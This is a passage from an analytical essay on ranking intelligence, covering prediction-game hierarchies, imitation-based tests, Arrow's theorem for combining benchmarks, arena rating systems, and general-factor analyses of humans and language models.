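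But real numbers can still represent the order. The members of the series could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master could score 1. Real numbers can also represent the order of all Alexander's levels, because there are only countably many programs to describe them. They fail only if every significant improvement must add at least some fixed amount to the score, and we can't determine from a ranking alone whether it must.

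### A ladder of prediction games

Ordinals also appear in a measure based on a children's game. Hibbard objected in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that universal intelligence favours simple environments and counts rewards from the first step, before an agent has had time to learn.

In Hibbard's game, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor "learns" an evader if it wins every round after some point. Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how much computing they can do, and the predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

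In the simplest version, level m contains all evaders with at most m internal states. An evader with one state remembers only the predictor's last choice, so there are only four such evaders. Hibbard's predictor keeps a list of candidates, predicts whatever the first one would do, and removes candidates that turn out to be wrong. The table shows the predictor's results when the candidates are in this order and its choice before the first round is set to 0.

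| Evader | Rounds the predictor loses |
|---|---|
| Always chooses 0 | None |
| Always chooses 1 | 1 |
| Copies the predictor's last choice | None |
| Does the opposite of the predictor's last choice | 1 and 3 |

After round 3, the predictor never loses to any of them. But it can't learn to predict an evader that alternates between 0 and 1, which takes two states. Hibbard would score the predictor (1, 3), where 1 is its level and 3 is the time it needs to reach that level (shorter is better).

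In the other version, evaders are programs, and the levels limit how fast their running time can grow as the game goes on. A predictor can learn every evader at a given level by running more and more candidate programs up to the time limit. Each wrong candidate causes at most one wrong prediction. But an evader with enough computing time can simulate the predictor and choose the opposite of its prediction, so no predictor can learn every evader.

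The scores are a poor measure of how much predictors differ. The levels come from a list of functions, and Alexander and Hibbard acknowledge that a lead of one level is little guide to how much harder the extra evaders are. A single failure can also determine the score, since a predictor that learns every evader except one at the lowest level scores 0. Alexander and Hibbard also prove that no program can always determine which of two predictors scores higher.

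They propose replacing the list with other measures of how fast functions grow. One uses ordinals. In the "slow-growing hierarchy", each new level adds 1 to the previous function, and levels with no level just before them, such as ω, combine the functions from lower levels.

| Level | Running time allowed after n rounds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| ω | n |
| ω + 1 | n + 1 |
| ω · 2 | 2n |
| ω² | n² |
| ω^ω | nⁿ |

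A "fast-growing hierarchy" starts with the function n + 1 and reaches 2n at level 1, because each level applies the previous function n times. It can rank more capable predictors but makes coarser distinctions among weak ones. Both hierarchies eventually run out, and every predictor beyond that point scores infinity.

Alexander and Hibbard also sort predictors with big-O notation, which computer scientists use to group running times that differ by at most a constant factor. A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is at most some constant times n². These classes make finer distinctions, but a predictor belongs to many of them and gets no single score. Alexander and Hibbard also offer versions that use hyperreal and surreal numbers, which again require a free ultrafilter.

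They defend these alternatives with a theorem that no real-number measure of growth can both give faster-growing functions higher scores and have no upper limit. If one did, functions scoring above 0, 1, 2 and so on could be combined into a function that outgrows them all. Its score would have to be higher than every whole number, which no real number is. But the theorem is about all functions, including those no program can compute. The running times of evaders form a countable set, so real numbers are enough to order them.

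Hibbard limits the evader's computing time but not the predictor's, so a predictor that took a century over each guess could outrank one that answered immediately. He sees some value in measuring what an agent can do regardless of the resources it uses.

### Ranking by imitation

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, proposes ranking agents by whether they can pass for each other. This generalises the Turing test, in which a judge converses with either a person or a machine and has to say which. Here the judge is agent B, which converses half the time with another copy of B and half the time with agent A pretending to be B, and has to guess which. A is at least as intelligent as B if B guesses right at most slightly more than half the time.

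The idea is that if A can do whatever B does, well enough to convince B, A must be at least as capable as B. A full comparison requires running the test in both directions.

| Can B detect A? | Can A detect B? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equal |
| No | Yes | A is more intelligent |
| Yes | No | B is more intelligent |
| Yes | Yes | No ranking |

The last row shows that two agents aren't always comparable, although Mitropolsky writes that they are. Suppose two companies each give their chatbot a secret password. Each chatbot could unmask the other by asking for the password its own company chose, so neither would rank at least as high as the other, even if one were better at everything else. A difference in style or language could have the same effect, just as a physicist who speaks no Finnish can't pass for a Finnish child.

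Bad judges cause the opposite problem. If a brilliant mathematician guessed at random when acting as judge, the guesses would be right half the time, so every agent, even one that never replied, would count as at least as intelligent as the mathematician. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), which develops the idea formally, also considers a version in which A must fool every agent, not only B. A silent agent would fail that test, but so would many capable agents with some small detectable difference.

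It is also unclear when the ordering is transitive. Mitropolsky gives an informal proof of transitivity for a special class of agents, in a modified test where the judge can consult a separate copy of itself. When judging, these agents must sometimes ask the other party to imitate a third agent, and the imitation must not depend on the earlier conversation. He says that transitivity in general is "tricky to prove".

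Even when a chain of comparisons works, the errors can add up. If B detects A 52% of the time and C detects B 52% of the time, additive transitivity guarantees only that C detects A at most 54% of the time. After 25 such steps the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer rules out any detection rate.

Mitropolsky sets aside time and computing resources "for now", so a judge who sees only the text can't distinguish an agent that needs a year for each reply from one that needs a second. A program that stored the code of 100 other agents, and ran whichever one it had to imitate, would rank at least as high as all of them. It would have no new abilities, and on a slow computer it might be useless.

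Letting the judge see how long each reply takes would help, since a fast agent can match a slow one's reply times by waiting, but not the reverse. But then the same program would rank lower on a slower computer, which conflicts with Chalmers's separation of speed from intelligence. The judge still couldn't see how much memory or electricity the imitation used.

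## Why do different ways of combining tests give different rankings?

Suppose system X scores 90 on one test and 30 on another, while system Y scores 60 and 55. The arithmetic mean ranks X first, by 60 to 57.5. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, ranks Y first, by about 57 to 52. If we count only how many tests each system wins, X and Y tie.

The arithmetic and geometric means rank X and Y differently because the first ranking depends on the differences between their scores and the second depends on the ratios. X leads by 30 points on one test and trails by 25 on the other, so X has the higher arithmetic mean. But X's score is only 1.5 times Y's on the first test, while Y's is 1.8 times X's on the second, so Y has the higher geometric mean.

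Changes in marking can reverse either ranking. If an examiner marks the second test out of 200 instead of 100, X's 30 becomes 60 and Y's 55 becomes 110, and the arithmetic mean now ranks Y first, by 85 to 75. Doubling the marks doesn't change the geometric ranking. If the examiner instead gives everyone 50 bonus points on the second test, the geometric mean ranks X first, by about 85 to 79, while the arithmetic ranking stays the same.

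### Arrow's theorem with tests as voters

We can avoid arguments about marking by discarding the scores and keeping only each test's ranking of the systems. The tests are then like voters and the systems like candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about such elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the theorem's five conditions for voters, and they can also be applied to tests.

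| Condition | What it requires | What giving it up would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the tests produce | The rule is safe only for some patterns of results |
| Social ordering | The overall ranking is complete and transitive | Some results are cycles or leave systems unranked |
| Weak Pareto | If every test ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking | X could beat Y on every test and still rank below it |
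| Non-dictatorship | No single test always prevails when it ranks one system above another | One test decides, and the rest can only break its ties |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how each test ranks those two | A third system can reverse the order of X and Y |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three systems and a finite number of tests. Alexander's ultrafilters could get around the theorem because they combine infinitely many tests.

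Few people would give up weak Pareto. Letting one test decide is reasonable if that test is much better than the others, but then the others are hardly worth running. Majority rule, which ranks X above Y if X wins on more tests, violates social ordering because it can produce cycles like the one among Ana, Ben and Cai.

A milder way to relax social ordering is to require strict rankings, but not ties, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that this always gives each test in some group a veto. If all the tests in the group rank X above Y, so does the combined ranking, but any one of them can prevent this by ranking Y above X. When every test has a veto, the result is much like ranking by dominance and treating undecided pairs as ties.

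Benchmarks, which are standard collections of tests for AI systems, often give up independence instead. Some rank systems by win rate, the share of its comparisons with other systems, across all the tests, that a system wins. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tests. The table lists the systems from best to worst on each group of tests, before and after system S joins.

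| Systems | On four tests | On three tests | On two tests | P's wins | Q's wins | R's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without S | P, Q, R | Q, R, P | R, P, Q | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| With S | P, Q, S, R | Q, S, R, P | R, P, Q, S | 16 | 19 | 9 |

P and Q are tied until S is added. Q beats S on all nine tests, but P loses to S on three, so Q gains more wins than P and takes first place, even though P still beats Q on six of the nine tests.

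The same thing happens with Borda counting, which gives each system points for its place on each test. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a history test from HELM, a large benchmark for language models, by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

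### What comparable scores would require

Arrow's theorem allows each test to supply only a ranking, but replacing rankings with scores doesn't by itself remove the impossibility. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it remains even if each voter's scores (here, each test's) have equal steps, unless we can compare the scores of different voters. If a test's unit is arbitrary, a lead of 30 points could equally well be a lead of 3 or 300, so a rule whose result doesn't depend on the unit can't weigh that lead against a lead of 25 on another test.

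Averaging test scores requires a common unit, so that a point on one test is worth a point on any other. It doesn't require a common zero, because giving everyone the same number of bonus points on one test raises every average equally. The geometric mean requires a true zero on each test but no common unit. It still involves a value judgment, because it treats doubling a score on any test as the same improvement.

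Scoring every test as a percentage doesn't give the tests a common unit. Zhang and Hardt point out that if one test is easier to improve on than another, an average rewards the easier improvements more. Someone building a system to top the ranking would work on that test first. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) raises a similar worry about functions that differ in difficulty, and considers partial orders as an alternative to a single ranking.

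Researchers sometimes rescale each test so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. The unit then depends on which systems are included. If a third system scores 0 on the first test and 50 on the second, Y's rescaled average is 0.83 and X's is 0.50. If the third system instead scores 80 and 0, X's average is 0.77 and Y's is 0.50. The ranking of X and Y therefore depends on the third system's scores, even though their own scores haven't changed.

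Grades offer a less demanding solution. An examiner could grade every system from "terrible" to "excellent" on each test and rank the systems by their median grade. With an odd number of tests, this method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions that are adapted to grades. A new system can't affect the grades of the others, so it can't change their order. The steps between grades don't have to be equal, but "good" in mathematics has to be comparable with "good" in translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies if each test can have its own thresholds. Percentiles in a fixed sample of people could serve as the grades, if we accept that outperforming 90% of people is an equal achievement on every test.

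### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt examined how much real rankings depend on such choices. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores, which they call "cardinal", and eleven that combine rankings, which they call "ordinal".

For each benchmark, they measured how much its tests disagreed, which they call diversity, on a scale from 0 (every test ranks the systems identically) to 1 (the rankings have nothing in common). They also searched for "irrelevant" changes that would disturb the overall ranking as much as possible. For cardinal benchmarks, they simulated replacing up to about 99% of each test's answer key with random answers. This keeps the systems in the same expected order on that test but shrinks the gaps between their scores. The table gives their results for three cardinal benchmarks.

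| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of systems reversed | Largest move by one system, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones.

These changes may not be irrelevant. Randomising half of an answer key halves every gap on that test, which has the same effect on the average as halving the test's weight. In the opening example, it would cut X's 30-point lead on the first test to 15, and Y's 25-point lead on the second would then put Y first. So the cardinal experiment measures how far someone could change a ranking by choosing the weights, with some tests counting up to 100 times as much as others. Weights unsurprisingly matter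 more when tests disagree, but OpenLLM was unstable even under a much milder change. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of every answer key intact, they could still reverse 13% of the pairs and move one system by 45% of the largest possible distance.

For ordinal benchmarks, the researchers took the top fifth of the systems and looked for a selection of weaker ones that would most change the order at the top. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one system moved half the largest possible distance or more. For the seven benchmarks of image generators, that could be as few as two places, because the top fifth of their 26 systems is about five. Two places would still matter to a buyer choosing between the first and third systems.

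### When majority rule gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem allows for every possible pattern of test results, but real tests may produce only patterns that are easier to combine into a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* looks for patterns that make majority rule transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Majority rule always satisfies independence, so adding a new system can't change the order of two existing ones.

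Gordienko and colleagues use measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. They first show that the problem occurs in practice, using three language models tested on HELM's formal logic questions. In the results below, higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better.

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
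| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. The example is a little artificial as a ranking of intelligence, because it counts a saving of less than a byte as much as a large difference in accuracy.

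They then tested three conditions, each of which is enough to rule out cycles. The first two also need an odd number of measures.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked | We can arrange the models in a line so that each measure has one best model and results get worse with distance from it on either side |
| Group-separable | Within any set of three or more models, there is a group that every measure ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest |
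| Distance-restricted | Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models |

On the questions about human ageing, the newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These three rankings are single-peaked when the older GPT-4 is in the middle of the line, because it never comes last. A cycle among three models requires each of them to come last on some measure, so there is no cycle here. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three measures.

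The researchers checked 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of measures, for a total of 3,486 cases. At least one condition held in every subject in 46.5% of the cases, but this share depended heavily on which measures they used. The next table gives the share of individual results that met each description when there were three measures.

| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority ranking is transitive |
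|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The top row is weak evidence for majority rule because using three accuracy measures is almost like using one. They differ only in details such as how much extra text they allow around the right answer. The bottom row is stronger evidence, because majority rule usually gave a consistent ranking even when the measures were quite different. But most of the sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to meet the conditions.

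Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine-learning repository, only four met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one system beat every other system even though the full ranking was inconsistent. For cases without such a winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it. A shortlist is less informative for a buyer than a full ranking, but it avoids imposing an order that the measures don't support.

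### Ratings from contests

Some rankings of AI systems use contests instead of tests with right answers. On LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like chess ratings.

The chess system is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A beats B is

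P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A model rated 1,300 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 64% of the time. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

In Elo's system, a player's rating changes after each contest by a fixed number K times the difference between the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss) and the result expected from the current ratings. The order of contests therefore affects the final ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A ends at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that order matters most for language models of similar strength.

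LMArena now avoids this problem by using the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The probability that the first of two AI models wins a vote is P = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the strengths of the first and second models. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 converts them to Elo points, which the site reports in the familiar range (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, *Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

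The method needs enough contests to link the models. According to *CoArena* (2026), there must be a chain of wins and a chain of losses from every model to every other. A model that never lost would fail this condition, and the method could not rate it, because a higher rating would always fit its record better.

This is the Rasch model with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. The zero is again arbitrary, so a model rated 1,500 isn't 25% better than one rated 1,200. If the formula is right, every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. But equal gaps in rating aren't necessarily equal gaps in intelligence, because voters may prefer an answer that is friendlier or better laid out.

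### Near-copies and cycles

The formula also implies that if A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A beats C at six to one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million votes about 129 models from 2023 and 2024.

The rule failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 contests that didn't end in a tie, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted. One likely explanation is that near-copies give similar answers, so votes depend on the few details where one is better, whereas a choice between very different answers is more a matter of taste. Bakshi and colleagues say their data don't establish the cause.

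Correcting for this moved no model by more than three places on the leaderboard, partly because about 89% of votes compared unrelated models. So the ratings were more accurate for ordering the models than for measuring the gaps between related ones.

Ratings can also hide cycles. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. With equal numbers of contests, all three get the same Bradley-Terry rating, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either side winning any contest. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo's system still has a single fixed point when results are cyclic, so ratings that settle are not evidence of a consistent order.

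There is little sign that large cycles are common in human votes about chatbots. Bakshi and colleagues tried models that allow for cycles and found that they predicted new votes almost no better than models that don't. But these results are averaged over many kinds of request, and cycles could still occur on particular kinds.

Changing the judge can have a larger effect. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares ratings from human votes, adjusted for style, with ratings from a tournament judged by a language model. Yi-large-preview ranked sixth in the human ratings and first in the tournament. Adjusting the tournament ratings for answer length moved it to fourth.

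### Who else is on the leaderboard

Bradley-Terry ratings, much like win rates, depend on the opponents. If every pair of models meets equally often, the ratings rank the models by total wins. We can treat Zhang and Hardt's nine tests as nine rounds in which every pair meets once. P and Q have equal ratings until S joins, and then Q has the higher rating, although P won six of their nine contests. The top-rated model on a leaderboard hasn't necessarily beaten every other model head to head.

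Fleisig and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. They ranked the models with and without the votes involving one family, such as the Claude models, and compared the order of the rest. Including a family moved some other models by up to four places. Part of this movement was chance, because removing the same number of votes at random also changed the order, but several shifts were larger than random removals could produce.

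A developer can also gain by entering the same model twice, because the two ratings will differ by chance and the developer can advertise the better one. In simulations based on LMArena data, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that the gain varied widely and that the models that benefited were close in score to several others, so a few extra points were enough to overtake them.

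The ratings also depend on who votes, in ways that even unlimited votes on every pair wouldn't reveal. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two imaginary populations choosing among models a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, there are ten equal groups with different rankings, and each person's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair, 60% of people in both populations prefer the alphabetically earlier model, so the votes and the ratings are identical. In the second population, a leaderboard's top three would include each person's favourite. In the first, the top three would be the models that 40% of people like least, and those people's favourite would come last.

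## Do humans, animals and machines share one scale of intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score loses less information about people than one might expect. The pattern is even stronger among language models. But having one scale for ranking people and another for ranking models doesn't give us a scale for ranking a person against a model.

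### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that all the tests depend partly on one general ability, called g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Such a factor is a weighted average of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. For example, if every pair of ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would capture 55%.

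Factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so a psychologist's choice of tests matters little. Ana, Ben and Cai are unusual in that the choice does matter for them, because each was best at a different task.

The cause of the correlations is less clear. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistic, which almost everyone accepts, from g as a single capacity in the mind. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the statistic can arise without the single capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests would have a general factor as strong as the one found in people, even though nobody in this example has a general ability.

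Either way, the factor describes differences within a population. If everyone in a sample had an equally good memory, memory would contribute nothing to the factor, however much they relied on it. The correlations also may not hold outside that population. A person who can multiply four-digit numbers instantly probably has a better vocabulary than average, but a pocket calculator has no vocabulary. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice too. A mouse's score on that factor ranks it among mice, and neither set of correlations provides a way to convert it into a human score.

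### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can run the same analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this first in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models and found three factors. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for four abilities familiar from research on people, but the data fitted a general factor and a second factor for reading, writing and knowledge.

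*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) has the largest of the recent samples, made up of open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer used major releases from the leading developers.

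| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variation captured by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of all variation |
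| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of all variation |

"Shared variation" excludes variation specific to a single test, so the two kinds of percentage aren't directly comparable. Zhu counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.

The general factor looks stronger in models than in people, but this may be partly because the samples of models mix small with large and old with new. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic and even shoe size would all correlate, because all three increase with age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age.

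Model size and release date account for part of the general factor. When Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models, the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar correction lowered the factor's share of the shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was wide enough to include no fall. A general factor remains after both corrections. The corrections are crude, because newer models are better partly through real progress, and subtracting the trend removes that too. They also don't remove the effects of overlapping training data, or of developers working to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

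Many of the models aren't independent cases either. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that many entries on the leaderboard Kearns used are modified copies of a few base models. The results therefore give more weight to the model families that people copied most. Ilić and Gignac had reduced 3,862 models to 591 for a similar reason.

### How many factors?

The number of factors depends partly on the researcher's rule for keeping them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a looser rule than Zhu in *From Benchmarks to Skills* and, according to Zhu, found eight factors in 60 models. Zhu kept a factor only if it captured more variation than expected from random numbers. With only 96 models, a second factor had to capture as much variation as about 1.6 tests, and the strongest candidate captured only as much as 0.9. A real but modest second ability could easily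 fail this check.

The number of large factors also depends on how the scores are spaced. Kearns tried a transformation that stretches the differences near the top and bottom of each test. Three sizeable factors then replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Zhu tried a transformation of the same type, but the largest factor's share rose to 92%. Both transformations kept the models in the same order on every test, so the ranking on each test can't determine how many abilities the models have.

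Krakauer thinks that models have recently begun to specialise. On five tests, the largest factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months, but each group contained only seven models. He also finds that most tests correlate negatively once he subtracts the general factor, and infers that models face a trade-off between abilities. The subtraction would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. His five tests have nearly equal weights, so subtracting the factor is much like subtracting each model's average, and each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If the remaining scores are equally variable across tests, their average correlation must be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer reports.

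A better way to judge a single score is to check how well it predicts results on a test that wasn't used to calculate it. Zhu did this with four benchmarks of paid work and of tasks for AI agents, leaving out one at a time. The plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors lost their advantage when Zhu used less accurate prediction methods. One number therefore summarized the performance of mid-2026 language models well, at least on tests like those in the set.

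Other tests might give a different result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis whose second factor was nicknamed "Claudiness", after the combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that the largest factor captures 50.5% of the variation across the problems in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, though both are collections of programming problems.

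The most striking example is Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. Psychologists regard them as one of the best single measures of reasoning in people. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave the picture version to ten models, the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten is a small sample, but if this result holds up, a test closely tied to g in people is almost unrelated to the general factor in models.

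### When the same score means different things

Suppose a person and a language model both score 70 on a reasoning test. To conclude that they reason equally well, we need measurement invariance, which means that the test relates scores to ability in the same way in both populations. A simple version of the relation is

score = a + b × ability + error

where a is the score that someone with zero on the ability scale would get, and b is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. If a is 20 and b is 4 for people, a score of 70 corresponds to an ability of 12.5. If models have seen many similar questions in training, a might be 50 for them, and the same 70 would correspond to an ability of only 5.

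*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) describes a weaker condition, metric invariance, in which b is the same in both populations but a may differ. A ten-point gap between two people would then represent the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap between two models. But we still couldn't tell from their scores whether a given person had more or less ability than a given model.

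The clearest failures so far involve personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three language models tended to agree with statements describing a trait and also with statements describing its opposite. Their answers didn't form the five groups that people's answers form. This is only indirect evidence about intelligence tests, where agreeing with everything doesn't earn a good score.

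Haznitrama and colleagues provide more direct evidence. One of their tests was a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen the wrong ones. Eleven people did well, and almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one version when the researchers added a written description of the picture. A person and a model could get the same middling score because the person forgot and the model misread the picture.

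The format also affected whether people or models scored higher. In an earlier study, people solved 81% of the picture versions of Raven's matrices, but a pilot group of nine solved only 43% of the multiple-choice text versions. The models usually did better with text. An examiner could therefore favour people or models by choosing the format, without changing the type of reasoning tested.

Results can still be compared. If a machine solves more of the puzzles than a person does, it is better at solving those puzzles, whatever the reason. Inferring general reasoning ability from the puzzles requires measurement invariance, but dominance doesn't, because it relies only on comparing results one task at a time.

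### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. To turn that into one number, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. They argue that for any model that does this, another model is about as plausible and gives very different scores. The problem is extreme for Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because changing the programming language can reverse the ranking.

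The two philosophers call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles our own, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI system's is the strangest yet. A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and can make mistakes that few people would.

A mistake that suggests a person lacks many abilities isn't good evidence of the same in a machine, because that inference relies on how abilities go together in people. A person who confused a strawberry with a toy poodle would probably be incapable of much else, but we can't conclude this about an image classifier. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone and which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high IQ score is good evidence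 that a person can do many other things, but not that a machine, such as Bostrom's hypothetical AI with an IQ of 6,455, can do them.

They limit this to single tasks or small ranges of tasks, which seems right, because failures across many unrelated tasks would show a lack of generality by their own definition. A single type of mistake can also matter a lot in practice, since a system that misreads drug doses is dangerous however well it does everything else.

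Two of their supporting claims are weaker, though their main argument doesn't depend on either. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they hold that intellectual skills correlate poorly even within our species, which is hard to reconcile with a factor that captures about half the variation in test scores. They also expect people to keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different architectures. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of abilities, but AI could still surpass us in every ability.

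### Humans, chimpanzees and mice

A common reply is that rough comparisons are still possible even if precise ones aren't. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence, has a page titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* The page answers no, but adds that humans can still "blow chimpanzees out of the water". By the same reasoning, a machine could be far more intelligent than us even if no exact scale exists.

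Humans don't strictly dominate other animals. Mice are better than people at identifying things by smell, so if tasks like that count, even a mouse and a human are incomparable under dominance. In 2007 Japanese researchers reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, although people later matched him with practice.

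Winning nearly every task can support a ranking almost as well as winning all of them. Suppose humans beat mice on 95 of 100 tasks and lose on the other five, always by the same margin. In a weighted average, mice rank higher only if their five tasks carry more than half the total weight, which means each must count, on average, more than 19 times as much as each of the others. People who disagree moderately about the weights will still agree that humans rank higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger against a comparison in which each side wins about half the tasks.

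The ranking still depends on the list of tasks. A list of mostly smell tasks would favour the mouse, and Leike and Hutter showed that if the list includes every computable environment, some choice of weights can put either side first. So the reply works only if there is a reason to restrict the list. Yudkowsky and Soares have one, because they care about whether machines could overpower us, and abilities such as science, planning and persuasion matter more for that than a sense of smell. For this purpose, "humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees" is a reasonable claim.

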